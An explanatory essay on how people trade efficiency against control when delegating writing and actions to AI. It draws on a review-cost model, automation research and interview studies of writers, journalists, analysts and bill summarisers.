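# The trade-off between efficiency and control in working with AI, and how the stakes of a task change it

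## What is gained and lost when a person hands work to an AI

Handing more work to an AI system saves a person time. Keeping more of the work, whether by writing, steering or checking, gives the person more say over the result but uses up some of the time the AI would have saved. Researchers who study how people work with machines describe this as a trade-off between efficiency and control. Many users say the balance should shift with the task, and they want more control over a text or an action when more depends on it.

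Suppose the manager of a small lettings office has two texts to write. One is an email telling tenants that the window cleaners are coming on Thursday. The other is a letter giving one tenant notice to leave. A court may later read the letter, and a wrong date in it could void the notice and cost the landlord months of rent. An AI system can draft either text in seconds. Most people would glance at the email and send it, but check the letter line by line or write it from scratch. Whether that is the right choice depends on factors that are easy to overlook, such as how good the manager is at finding the AI's mistakes and how many mistakes she makes herself.

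### Efficiency, control and stakes

Efficiency means the time and effort a person saves by using AI, after subtracting the time spent instructing, checking and correcting it. People often don't subtract that time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Counting only the analysts' own time strongly favors the second, but Lijo treats the twenty-eight-minute difference as work left for whoever later finds the wrong figures.

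Checking and redoing an AI's work can use up most of the time it saves. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tested AI on 220 professional tasks that took experienced professionals an average of 404 minutes each. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, finished about ninety times faster. But an expert needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, and the researchers assumed that the expert would redo the task from scratch whenever the AI's version was no better than the human one, which was 61% of the time. On that assumption, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI, and using the older GPT-4o was slower.

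Redoing everything is a harsh assumption, and AI systems have improved a good deal since. But even when Lijo assumed no redoing, the gain was only about 3.6 times, because the 109 minutes of review is more than a quarter of the time the original job took. A more accurate AI doesn't reduce that review time unless people learn to review faster or stop reviewing.

Control means a person's power to determine the result. The manager can start the letter herself, setting down the facts and the tone before the AI adds anything. She can steer the AI by telling it which clause of the lease to rely on and asking for another attempt. She can ask for several drafts and choose one. She can also correct a complete draft that the AI wrote, which is called post-editing, or reject the draft and do without it. Post-editing takes less effort than starting the letter herself, but it gives her less control because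 it tends to leave the AI's structure and argument in place.

The final say is the power to accept, change or reject an AI's output before anyone uses it. A manager who approves an AI's letter without reading it has the final say but has determined almost none of its content. She can also have a lot of control without the final say if she guides the writing of every sentence and then lets the software send the letter without her approval.

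Stakes are how much people lose if the result is bad. They include harm to others, blame and damage to reputation, and they depend heavily on whether anyone can undo the result. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading algorithms caused billions of dollars in losses within minutes. Market managers with adequate trading logs can often repair that damage, but nobody can do the same after a pacemaker fails. High stakes don't imply a high chance of error. An AI may get a notice letter right nearly every time, since the letter is close to a form, but could easily put the wrong day in the harmless email about the window cleaners.

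### Levels of automation

Engineers were classifying degrees of control long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated vehicles that search the sea floor and recover objects, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation. These range from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting alone. At one level in between, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the list was a reply to the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that it had not been meant as guidance for designers.

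*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) also divides the work into stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. How much a machine does can vary from one stage to the next. The manager could let the AI look up the lease and work out the earliest lawful date, then decide whether to give notice and post the letter herself.

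Shneiderman prefers to treat human control and automation as two separate dimensions. He objects to placing them at opposite ends of a single line because that implies that every gain in automation reduces control. A camera, for example, automates a great deal, but the person holding it still feels in charge of the picture.

This seems right as a point about design. A drafting tool that puts the relevant line of the lease beside each date in the letter does more of the work and also makes the letter easier to check. But the manager has to use the tool she has, and once its design is fixed she faces the trade-off again, because each minute she spends reading reduces the time the tool saves her.

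### A cost model of checking

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers an expected-value rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for faults. The rule uses the probability that each of them misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how serious those mistakes are, and how often faults occur. Similar arithmetic works for deciding how much of an AI's draft to read.

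Let *p* be the chance that the draft contains a serious error, and *L* the loss if that error goes out. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing the draft, mostly the reviewer's time. The catch rate *c* is the share of serious errors that the reviewer notices and stops. Sending the draft unread costs *p·L* on average. Reviewing it costs *r*, and the errors that slip past the reviewer still cost (1 − *c*)·*p·L*. So review pays when

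*c·p·L* > *r*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $10, one draft in twenty has a serious error (*p* = 0.05), and the manager catches four errors in five (*c* = 0.8). Review then pays whenever an error would cost more than $250. An error in the window-cleaner email would cost far less, since at worst it would irritate some tenants. If a faulty notice would cost $5,000 in rent, a $10 review saves $200 on average.

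Suppose she is much worse at spotting errors, as some reviewers were in experiments with doctors and programmers, and catches only 14% of them. The threshold rises from $250 to about $1,430. A poor reviewer should review less often because she catches fewer errors for the same $10.

Under this rule, a small difference in skill can also reverse the decision. With $1,000 at stake, a manager who catches 21% of errors should review every draft, and one who catches 19% should review none. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a more general version of this. In its model of a rational worker, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can produce very different behaviour, and some workers reduce their checking to a level that benefits them but hurts their employer.

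Several recent papers reach nearly the same rule and add useful complications. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that reviewers sometimes change correct entries, so review can add errors as well as remove them. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to everything else waiting for the same reviewer as a drawback of review, so a busy office should check less than a quiet one.

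Lijo lets the reviewer choose how long to look for errors, and assumes that a steady search finds most of them early and fewer as it goes on. If the reviewer looks for exactly as long as the stakes justify, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't change the share of finished texts that still contain an error, until the AI is so good that looking is no longer worthwhile. The result is exact only for that kind of search, but it shows that more accurate drafts don't necessarily lead to more accurate letters.

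The manager has another option, which is to write the letter herself. Call the cost of doing so *W*, and her own rate of serious error *q*. Writing it herself beats reviewing the AI's draft when

*L*·((1 − *c*)·*p* − *q*) > *W* − *r*.

The bracket holds the difference between two error rates, that of a reviewed draft and that of her own letter. On the right is the extra cost of writing. If writing takes $60 of her time and she makes a serious error once in two hundred letters (*q* = 0.005), then with the better catch rate of 0.8 her own letter is the cheaper choice only when more than $10,000 is at stake. The average cost of each course of action, counting time and expected losses together, looks like this:

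| Loss if an error goes out | Send the draft unread | Review it, catching 80% | Review it, catching 14% | Write it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5 | $11 | $14 | $61 |
| $1,000 | $50 | $20 | $53 | $65 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $110 | $440 | $110 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $510 | $2,160 | $310 |

As the stakes rise, the best choice for the good reviewer changes from sending the draft unread, to reviewing it, to writing the letter herself. People describe this pattern when they say they want more control over higher-stakes work.

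At every level of stakes, the poor reviewer does better either to trust the AI completely or to write the letter herself. Writing it herself becomes cheaper than using an unread draft when the stakes reach about $1,330, which is below the level at which reviewing the draft would become cheaper than using it unread. Reviewing is the best choice at some level of stakes only if *c* is greater than (*r*/*W*)·(1 − *q*/*p*), which is 15% with these numbers. Whether reviewing is ever the best choice therefore depends heavily on *r*/*W*, the cost of checking relative to the cost of doing the work.

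*The Checking Problem* (2026) likewise argues that regulated firms benefit from an AI tool when checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when the tool copies fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as much work as making the decision. The manager can easily check the date in the notice letter against the lease. If the AI had also advised on whether to evict the tenant or offer a repayment plan, the manager could hardly check that advice without thinking the whole matter through.

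Contrary to the common-sense view, higher stakes can also strengthen the case for using an AI draft. Suppose the manager writes a notice letter only once a year and gets something important wrong one time in fifty. A reviewed draft, at the 80% catch rate, goes wrong one time in a hundred, so writing the letter herself takes longer and produces more errors. In general, if *q* is at least (1 − *c*)·*p* and writing takes longer than review, no stakes are high enough to justify writing the text oneself on grounds of error alone. Higher stakes make the difference between the two error rates matter more, but they don't change which rate is lower. As AI systems improve and *p* falls, this should become true of more tasks.

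### What the model leaves out

That conclusion assumes that people will keep catching the same share of errors as the AI improves, and they probably won't. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) cited older experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. She added that operators stop monitoring a machine properly once it has worked well for a long time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the point to AI output: as errors become rarer, human inspectors miss a larger share of those that remain.

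The effect could be large. Suppose a new system cuts the share of drafts with errors from 5% to 1%, but the manager stops expecting errors and catches only 14% of them instead of 80%. The share of sent letters with errors would fall only from 1% to 0.86%, because her weaker checking would cancel out nearly all of the improvement.

Part of this is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even against contradictory information. A mistaken belief about *p* can do similar damage without any lapse of attention. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs written by another AI, after planting a wrong figure in 30% of them. When told the true rate, the reviewer always checked, and no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing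 in 29 of 40 briefs, and wrong figures survived in 22.5% of the 40. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. The reviewer was software with the costs spelled out in its prompt, so the experiment is not evidence of how people behave, but it shows how much a catch rate can depend on what the reviewer believes about the drafter.

The manager doesn't know *p* either. By Lijo's calculation, to be 95% confident that errors occur in fewer than about 0.85% of drafts, she would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Few offices send that many eviction notices. Her estimate of *L* will be rough too, and an average may be the wrong thing to minimise. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100,000 counts as an average loss of $1,000, which is reasonable for a large company but much less so for a small office that would not survive the loss. *GDPval* acknowledges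 a related gap in its estimates of time and cost, which leave out catastrophic mistakes. Other experts who rated a sample of GPT-5's failures judged about 3% to be catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and insults to customers.

Other reasons for keeping control have little to do with errors in the text. One is accountability. If the notice is defective, the landlord will want an explanation from the manager, and she cannot pass the question on to the software. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, if she delegates the checking too, somebody has to verify the checker, and the chain ends with a person. Some of this fits into *L* as the cost of blame. But a person may also think that a tenant who is about to lose a home should get a letter that a human has thought about, and that obligation is hard to convert into dollars.

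A person who hands work to an AI can also lose skill. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of plant monitors relied on what they had learned as manual operators, and that their successors would not have that knowledge. A manager who never writes a notice letter will slowly lose the ability to write one, and then the ability to judge one. In the cost model, *q* rises and *c* falls because of a long series of decisions that each looked efficient when she made them.

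People also enjoy doing some kinds of work. Shneiderman mentions baking and playing the piano, which people do largely for their own sake. People can enjoy doing paid work too. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

Ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own work, is closely related to this but depends only loosely on the stakes. The manager may feel no ownership of the eviction notice, which could cost thousands, and still refuse any help with three lines in a colleague's leaving card.

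## Summarising government bills and Reddit posts: an interview study of 2022

The lettings manager is a fictional character, written to weigh the stakes. In *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) put a similar choice to real people. Sixteen participants wrote summaries of US government bills, news articles and Reddit posts, then tried five ways of sharing such work with an AI. Cheng and colleagues concluded from their answers that writing software could sort tasks by importance and do more of the unimportant ones on its own. This appealing idea rests on remarks from very few people, and the bills differed from the Reddit posts in more than importance.

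### Five ways to share the writing

Cheng and colleagues started by reviewing systems that other researchers had built. Their search turned up 692 papers, and they kept 70, all from 2011 or later, in which people used AI to produce a text. Papers in which people only supplied training data or graded the output didn't count. The 70 papers contained five ways of working:

| Way of working | What the person does | Who starts | Does the AI keep revising? |
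|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the output | Sets the length, style or keywords, then gets a text | Person | No |
| Selecting or rating | Chooses among finished texts, or scores them | AI | No |
| Post-editing | Corrects a complete draft | AI | No |
| Interactive editing | Edits a draft while the AI rewrites the rest to match | AI | Yes |
| Writing with suggestions | Writes, and takes or ignores what the AI offers | Person | Yes |

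A person chatting with a current AI system can mix several of these, as the lettings manager could with her letter.

For the interviews, Cheng and colleagues hired people in the United States through the freelancing site Upwork. The participants included editors, students, a publicist and an engineer, all with some experience of editing or summarising. Each spent an hour summarising two Reddit posts about scams or finance, two news articles and two bills. Within two days, each had a 90-minute interview and tried a prototype of all five ways of working, in random order.

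The prototypes contained no AI. The researchers had written the "AI" summaries themselves, and for the fifth prototype one of them posed as a bot in a shared document, adding sentences in grey and comments in the margin. This approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, lets designers learn what people want from a tool before building it, and keeps a poor model's errors from affecting the answers. But participants were guessing when they talked about speed, since none of them had to deal with a real model's mistakes.

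### What participants thought of speed and control

In the guiding prototype, participants moved sliders for length and formality and highlighted the passages the summary should cover. They found this quick because they didn't have to write anything, and most liked the control it gave them. One planned to send short summaries to staff and longer, more formal ones to the boss. The complaint was that they couldn't edit the summary once it appeared.

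Guiding also did well in a study with a working model. In *Harnessing the Power of LLMs*, Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2023) had 40 people with experience in journalism, editing or writing produce headlines for 20 news articles each. One group wrote unaided. Another chose from three headlines by GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. A third picked keywords for the model to emphasise before choosing, and the last could also edit the chosen headline. Twenty evaluators then ranked the headlines from 1 (best) to 6. Headlines from people who picked keywords averaged 3.4, against 3.7 for those who only chose and 3.8 for those who wrote unaided. Picking keywords and choosing was also much faster than writing unaided, so in this task people gained some control and still saved time.

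Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants thought selecting from three finished summaries was very efficient, but many complained that it gave them too little control. One said that if all three were poor, the job was just picking "the least bad one". Another admitted to being less "mentally invested" when choosing than when writing, which timing the task would not reveal. In the cost model, review takes little effort when people select, but selecting may also lower the catch rate.

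Ding and colleagues found that the headlines people chose from three candidates ranked below those that GPT-3.5 produced with no human involved, which averaged 3.2. This is surprising, because a choice of three should help, or at least do no harm. But the figure for the model alone rests on just 20 headlines, so its better ranking may be due to chance.

Participants disagreed most about post-editing. One expected it to save "a lot of time and energy". Another, a freelance writer, thought it would take as much work as starting from scratch, because she wanted the summary in her own words and the AI had already taken one way of phrasing it. Both could change whatever they liked, but they expected this control to take very different amounts of effort. The effort depends on how much the draft differs from what the person wanted, and for someone with strong views about wording, it will nearly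 always differ a lot.

Experiments with working models mostly support the doubters. *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), a companion experiment by an overlapping team, had 72 people summarise real documents, some by hand and some by editing a summary they were given. For Reddit posts, people who edited an AI summary produced worse results than people who wrote their own, and were not significantly faster. For British news articles, quality was about the same either way. Editing an AI summary appeared faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only 12 people.

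In the headline experiment, the option to edit added time without improving the ranking. Participants who had it changed an average of 8.5 of the 20 headlines, usually in small ways such as toning down a sensational phrase. They didn't feel more in control, although Ding and colleagues had expected them to. This is weak evidence about control, because the survey asked whether participants could "influence the final headlines", which was true in every group, and each participant tried only one way of working.

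Some evidence also supports the freelance writer's worry about her own words. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI drafts to match their personal style. The edited texts moved towards how they wrote unaided but remained closer to the AI's style than to their own.

Interactive editing was the least convincing of the five as a way to save time. Participants picked a replacement for a word in the first sentence, and the rest of the summary changed to match. Many liked being able to explore different versions this way, but they worried that a small correction would "ripple" through sentences they had already settled, and that every choice would produce more text to check. One participant wanted editorial choices to be final. Interactive editing could therefore create extra work while leaving people less sure of the result. Cheng and colleagues suggested letting users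 preview the AI's changes and limit how far they spread.

People writing with suggestions controlled the text, since they wrote it themselves and could ignore the bot. They still found the process slow, and many found the bot intrusive. They lacked control over when suggestions appeared. One participant felt more in control of timing with interactive editing, where nothing happened until the user pressed a button, and asked what would happen if "you want to think about your first sentence". Cheng and colleagues recommended letting users switch off automatic suggestions and request help with a button instead.

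Studies of working tools have confirmed both points. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), many users of the writing assistant CoAuthor reported a strong sense of control, because they wrote their own text and could choose whether to take a suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how completions that pop up beside the cursor interrupt a writer's own ideas, and how a single polished suggestion can become the default. These findings are compatible, because a writer who freely accepts each suggestion may feel in charge of a text whose direction the suggestions have changed.

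A button is the simplest remedy for bad timing, and *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) also recommends help on request, but notes that writers may then forget it is available. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), sixteen people spent a week with a tool that let them create AI helpers and decide when each should step in. A pause in typing was not enough of a signal, because the writer may be stuck, concentrating or rereading, so users also described a condition in words, such as a claim that lacks evidence. Participants still often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow, though they minded them less when the display was light and the wording didn't tell them what to do. AI suggestions seem to have become more useful since 2022, but interruptions still seem unwelcome.

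### "A serious and important task"

Most of Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted at least to proofread an AI summary and have the final say over it. They differed on how much more control they wanted, often for reasons unrelated to stakes. One was willing to give up some control because summarising was not especially creative work. Many felt that using an AI summary with only light corrections was close to plagiarism, and wanted to rewrite it.

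The finding on stakes is based on two participants, P7 and P8. P7, a freelance editor, wanted more control when summarising the bills because that was a more "serious and important task". P8, the freelance writer who doubted that post-editing would save work, would be more lenient about the Reddit posts, where a summary was good enough if it outlined the key points. In their discussion, Cheng and colleagues write more broadly that participants felt more responsibility, and so wanted more control, when working on professional tasks or on texts that seemed important.

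That may well be true of the others, but the interviewers never asked about importance. For each prototype, they asked how the experience would differ between the Reddit posts and the bills. P7 brought up importance without being asked, which is some evidence, but nobody knows how many of the other 15 would have agreed or how much time they would have given up for the extra control. P8's remark is also about how complete a summary must be, which isn't quite the same as how much control someone wants over it.

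The bills were also harder, and participants described them as dry, repetitive and full of jargon. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their familiarity with government bills at 3.9 on average, against 5.5 for Reddit posts and 6.6 for online news. P7 gave bills a 3 and Reddit a 5. Someone who wants to supervise a bill summary closely may therefore want to because of the stakes, or simply because the bill is difficult.

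P8's ratings are slight evidence the other way. She gave both bills and Reddit posts a 1 for familiarity, so her relaxed attitude to Reddit can't have come from knowing the site well. But someone unfamiliar with both can usually follow a Reddit post and often can't follow a bill, so her ratings don't separate importance from difficulty either. A study that did so would need an easy document that matters a lot and a hard one that hardly matters.

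Participants also had very little at stake in the interviews. They tried every prototype on the same news article and had to imagine using it on the bills. Each received $60, and nothing in the procedure made a bad summary of a bill worse for them than a bad summary of a Reddit post. P7 described how important the *document* felt, and might behave differently with a real reader and a deadline.

The two explanations call for different remedies. In the cost model, importance raises *L*, the loss if an error goes out, which is a reason to review a draft or write the text oneself. Unfamiliarity lowers *c*, the share of errors a reviewer catches, and raises *q*, the rate at which the person makes errors when writing alone. Someone who can't follow a bill will gain little from being able to edit its summary. Cheng and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since they also recommended built-in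 dictionaries, search and a way to ask questions about the source.

One participant said she probably wouldn't use AI on a long text about an unfamiliar subject, because she couldn't tell whether the AI was writing what she wanted. Her argument is only partly convincing, because she would need the same understanding to write the summary herself. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, half of the people summarising British news said they lacked background knowledge, for example about cricket, compared with 8% of those summarising Reddit posts. Lai and colleagues thought a ready-made summary helped in these cases by giving people somewhere to start. But they didn't test legal or medical documents, where a fluent summary that its editor doesn't understand could do the most damage.

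Experts on bills have since tried real models on them. The Congressional Research Service, which writes bill summaries for the US Congress, hoped in 2024 that AI would soon give its staff more time for analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that the service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reported. Donfried wanted to keep a "highly skilled human in the loop".

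The service ran these tests over two years, so the figure is probably weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A summary can also miss such standards without containing a serious error. Still, trouble with jargon can't explain the caution of professional bill analysts. Their case for control rests on both high standards and the poor record of AI drafts, so it involves a high *p* as well as a high *L*. Better models would weaken this case even if bills stayed just as important.

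### Sorting tasks by importance

Cheng and colleagues proposed that systems classify tasks by importance, automate more of the writing when a text matters less, and invite people to do more of the generating and editing when it matters more. They did not build or test such a system. They called their study formative, an early step to guide design, and acknowledged that people might report different experiences after longer use of real models.

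The Congressional Research Service has reached a similar position in practice. The Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* describes Donfried's testimony, which included a plan to break summary writing into steps. An AI tool could pick out the bills going to the floor of the House or Senate, and analysts would concentrate on those. The service mostly needs help with the backlog of bills that never get that far. Without AI, those bills may go unsummarised for a long time, so an imperfect draft is more attractive than it would be if an analyst were free.

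Software can look up whether a bill is going to the floor, but most writing has no such label, and the text alone is a poor guide to the stakes. The Reddit posts in the study were about scams and finance. A summary that dropped the warning from one of them could cost a reader their savings, while a summary of a bill that dies in committee may never affect anybody. One participant said she couldn't tell which details would matter without knowing the audience, and another said a lawyer might need different information from an ordinary reader. A classifier given only the document would have to guess both the stakes and the audience, and its worst mistake would be to remove human involvement from an important text that looked trivial.

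A classifier would need to take account of more than importance. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) identifies importance as one of four factors that affect how much control writers give up, along with time pressure, confidence in their own ability and trust in the AI. A classifier that used only importance would offer to write the lettings manager's leaving card, because the stakes are low.

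Cheng and colleagues separately recommended offering editing in every way of working, which reduces the risk. A system could then write all of an unimportant text and still let the user change it. But editing only helps if people use it. P7, who wanted more control over the bills, called an AI summary an "authority" and expected most people to go along with it. P8 said that making large changes felt like going against the AI.

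Some of Lai and colleagues' participants noticed the same deference in themselves, even though nobody had told them whether a person or a machine had written the summary. Lai and colleagues also found no strong relationship between the quality of a summary and how much participants changed it. Some rewrote good summaries to suit their own taste, and others made only a few changes whatever they were given.

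## Writers, journalists and analysts who decide what to keep for themselves

Cheng and colleagues had remarks about importance from only two people. Later interviewers heard the same wish from writers, journalists and data analysts, and learned more about which parts of a job these workers would hand over to AI. Nearly all of this evidence is what people said they wanted, mostly in groups of fewer than thirty, and some of them were discussing tools that didn't exist.

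Reza and colleagues interviewed 15 writers in North American and European cities for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*. All the writers were under 35 and used ChatGPT, and 11 had written professionally. Their work included research papers, newspaper articles, novels, poems and diaries. The interviewers divided the writing process into planning, putting ideas into sentences, reviewing, and overseeing the whole, and asked how AI affected the writers' sense of ownership in each part.

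### Time, importance, confidence and trust

Time was the simplest of the four factors that Reza and colleagues identified. Several writers in a hurry typed messy bullet points and had ChatGPT turn them into prose. Confidence also mattered. A hobbyist fantasy writer got help describing settings, a weak point, but wanted to write the characters' conversations and thoughts unaided. An essayist who didn't trust the AI's style found "a few nitpicks in any paragraph" and so kept "a total sense of ownership". The fourth factor was importance.

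These factors match the quantities in the cost model fairly well. A deadline raises *W*, the cost of writing the text oneself. Low confidence is a high estimate of *q*, one's own error rate, and distrust is a high estimate of *p*, the AI's error rate. Importance corresponds to *L*. None of the four factors corresponds to the catch rate, perhaps because the writers took their ability to find the AI's mistakes for granted.

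W2, who writes short stories, explained most clearly how a task's importance affects how much to delegate to AI. On a very important project, W2 would reduce the AI's role until it was "just like an editor who works for you", whose changes W2 could accept, reject or revise. For an email that didn't matter much, W2 said, "I would give it almost all the work, honestly."

So the kind of work the AI does would change with the task, as well as the amount. It writes the email for W2 to look over, but W2 writes the important text and has the AI comment on it. Two people could use an AI for the same amount of time and give it completely different roles.

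W2 may not have been talking about stakes, though. The phrase was "very, very important *to me*". A short story can mean a great deal to its author even if a bad one would harm nobody, and a careless email can lose someone a job. W2 was also comparing a creative text with a functional one. Reza and colleagues' examples of low-stakes writing are routine emails and straightforward professional messages. A newspaper writer in the study was happy to let Gmail finish a message with "Yours sincerely", and noticed the irony. The interviews can't show whether writers give up control over such messages because little depends on them or because they express little of the writer.

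The writers wanted the final say over trivial texts as well as important ones, but the importance of a text affected who started it and who wrote the sentences.

Reza and colleagues reviewed 109 research papers on AI-assisted writing and found no system that took editorial control away from the writer, so having the final say also doesn't distinguish one tool from another. The people they interviewed cared more about how the AI's text reached them. One novelist said that suggestions in a pop-up window would leave ownership intact, but that text inserted directly into the document would probably take some of it away. The novelist also wanted to be able to switch the suggestions off while absorbed in writing.

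### Guarding ideas or guarding sentences

These writers mostly wanted to control the ideas in non-fiction and academic work, and the sentences in fiction. One was glad to have ChatGPT organise and polish a text as long as the ideas came from the writer, because "the ideas are the core part of the writing". The novelist thought of plots and themes as already "out in the ether", but saw sentence-level decisions as "what sets me apart as a writer".

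The novelist also writes research papers, and was "fine to delegate the vast majority of that process" because the conventions are so rigid. What people delegate therefore depends at least as much on the kind of text as on the person, and the same writer may refuse all help with a sentence in one text but hand over whole pages of another.

Other studies have found similar divisions. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a professional creative writer felt unable to claim a story because the AI's prose was so unlike their own. Several amateurs felt strong ownership as long as the AI expanded on their own ideas, and one compared it to having a book editor. In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, a student wanted to write the interpretation unaided because "that's the part where my personality and identity get into the text".

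This is a problem for any tool that offers a single setting from less AI to more. A scientist and a novelist may both want more control over an important text, but over different parts of it. The scientist would welcome help with the prose but not with the argument, while the novelist might accept a suggested plot but want to write the prose without AI. Imitating the novelist's style more closely wouldn't solve this, and for some writers it may make things worse. A screenwriter told Reza and colleagues of feeling "a little violated" at the thought of an AI trained to copy the screenwriter's personal style.

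### What science journalists would hand over

In *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me*, Nishal, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 freelance science journalists about pitches, the short proposals they write to persuade editors to commission stories. Pitches are unpaid and often rejected, so freelancers have good reason to save time on them.

The journalists looked at mock-ups of four tools. One was an open chat, and another helped with set steps such as rewording an opening. A third commented on a pitch the journalist had written, flagging problems with accuracy, clarity or bias. The last matched journalists with outlets looking for stories and drafted the whole pitch automatically. Half of the journalists ranked the commenting tool first. Five preferred the automatic one, but said they valued it for finding opportunities rather than for its drafts.

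Most were happy to let an AI search for outlets, data, earlier coverage and people to interview, as long as they decided what to use. They also welcomed criticism they could ignore. They were much less willing to accept a story idea or a first draft. One journalist compared this to cooking with a robot. It could measure out the ingredients, but if it cooked the meal, she would lose the part she liked.

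Some of their reasons were practical. One of them said that checking an AI's pitch against its sources was "way harder than reading the study and then writing your own". If so, *r* is greater than *W*, and the draft saves no time for anyone who intends to check it. Another worried that seeing the AI's angle too early would make it hard to see the story any other way. Editing the draft afterwards wouldn't supply the angles she had missed, so she would need to explore the story before asking the AI.

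Stakes explain only a little of this. A bad pitch reaches one editor and doesn't misinform the public, yet almost all the journalists rejected AI-written text for the main parts of a pitch. To two of them, automation seemed acceptable for short news pitches but not for pitches for long investigative features. Others would use an AI draft when they were exhausted, expected a rejection or had a dull story based on a press release.

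Nishal and colleagues treat these exceptions as compromises that circumstances force on people, against their professional values. But a journalist who lets an AI draft a dull pitch and spends the hour saved on a better story could be acting on those values. The freelancers also have to keep proving themselves to new editors, so staff reporters may care less whether they or an AI wrote a draft.

### Why higher stakes raise the wish for control

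Data analysts spoke about stakes more directly in *I Need to Find That One Chart* (Gu, Palani and Setlur, 2026). Ten people returned to a data analysis they had done in conversation with an AI at least a week earlier. Each wrote it up for a non-technical executive and for a technical analyst, using a prototype that could draft summaries from the parts they selected. All but one wanted to stay involved in the summarising. Four of the ten stressed control over the content when the stakes were high, as in a presentation or an external report.

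One of the four said that for a big presentation it was more important to be able to "stand behind what I've done". Another wanted "tight control" over the wording and wouldn't share a text that didn't sound like the person sending it. These are different worries, and a tool could address one without addressing the other. The interviews include at least four reasons for wanting control: fear of error, accountability, authorship, and duty to the reader.

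Someone who fears an error wants a chance to catch it before it does damage. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied this with 20 computer science students and an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it emailed a professor. They rated that wish at 4.65 out of 5, and their trust fell to 3.10. Finding the right file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes in the researchers' view, but it didn't produce the same reaction. The students could check the file, but they couldn't recall an email once the agent had sent it.

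Whether an action can be undone is part of the stakes, so this result mostly shows which part of the stakes bothered the students. It comes from a single emailing task done from a test account. Still, the students were unhappy when the agent acted without a preview, even if they rated the result a success. A preview and a chance to stop the action would have prevented much of this unhappiness. A worried person can also ask others to help with the checking. One writer in Reza and colleagues' study, who doubted that an AI could judge whether readers would understand a text, sent drafts to friends and colleagues instead.

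Even if an AI never made mistakes, analysts would still have to answer questions about the work they present, so they need to understand it as well as control it. In one summary from Gu and colleagues' study, the analyst explained that the AI had first filled gaps in the data with averages, that the analyst had asked for these to be removed, and that the reader should double-check the file. Someone who had only approved a polished summary might not have known this. Being able to choose what goes into a summary and trace each statement back to the analysis would meet both needs. An approve button alone could make matters worse by making people answerable for something they can't explain.

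Authorship requires the person to do some of the work. *Who Owns the Text?* found that writers' sense of ownership fell by roughly one point on a seven-point scale when they had AI suggestions, and accurate suggestions can cause such a loss as easily as poor ones. One participant in *Co-Writing with AI* would be "ashamed" to call themselves a writer after letting AI do the writing. Writing the part that feels like their own, whether that is the argument or the sentences, would give that person the control they need in a way that more checking would not.

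Some participants in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* judged ownership by effort and wouldn't call a draft their own until they had spent a long time editing it. For them, extra work might satisfy the wish for control even if it didn't improve the text. This reason for doing extra work gets stronger the more a text means to its writer.

Writers have a duty to give readers accurate work, which they can meet by checking it carefully. But they may also owe readers honesty about whose abilities they are judging. One journalist felt that sending an editor an AI-written opening would present "a false version of myself", and another said an editor couldn't tell from such a pitch whether the reporter understood the story. Disclosing the use of AI would partly address this concern, but an editor who wants a sample of the reporter's writing still needs the reporter to write one.

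A reader might also expect attention from the writer, and people disagree about whether using AI shows a lack of it. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who had asked AI for advice on dealing with others. A few thought it insincere when someone else did this, but most took it as a sign of effort. One woman almost cried when she learned that her mother had consulted an AI about how to talk to her, because she was touched by the trouble her mother had taken. A rule that every word must come from a human would have ignored what mattered to her. But all 26 used AI this way themselves, and other recipients may be less forgiving.

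### More help with the messages that matter

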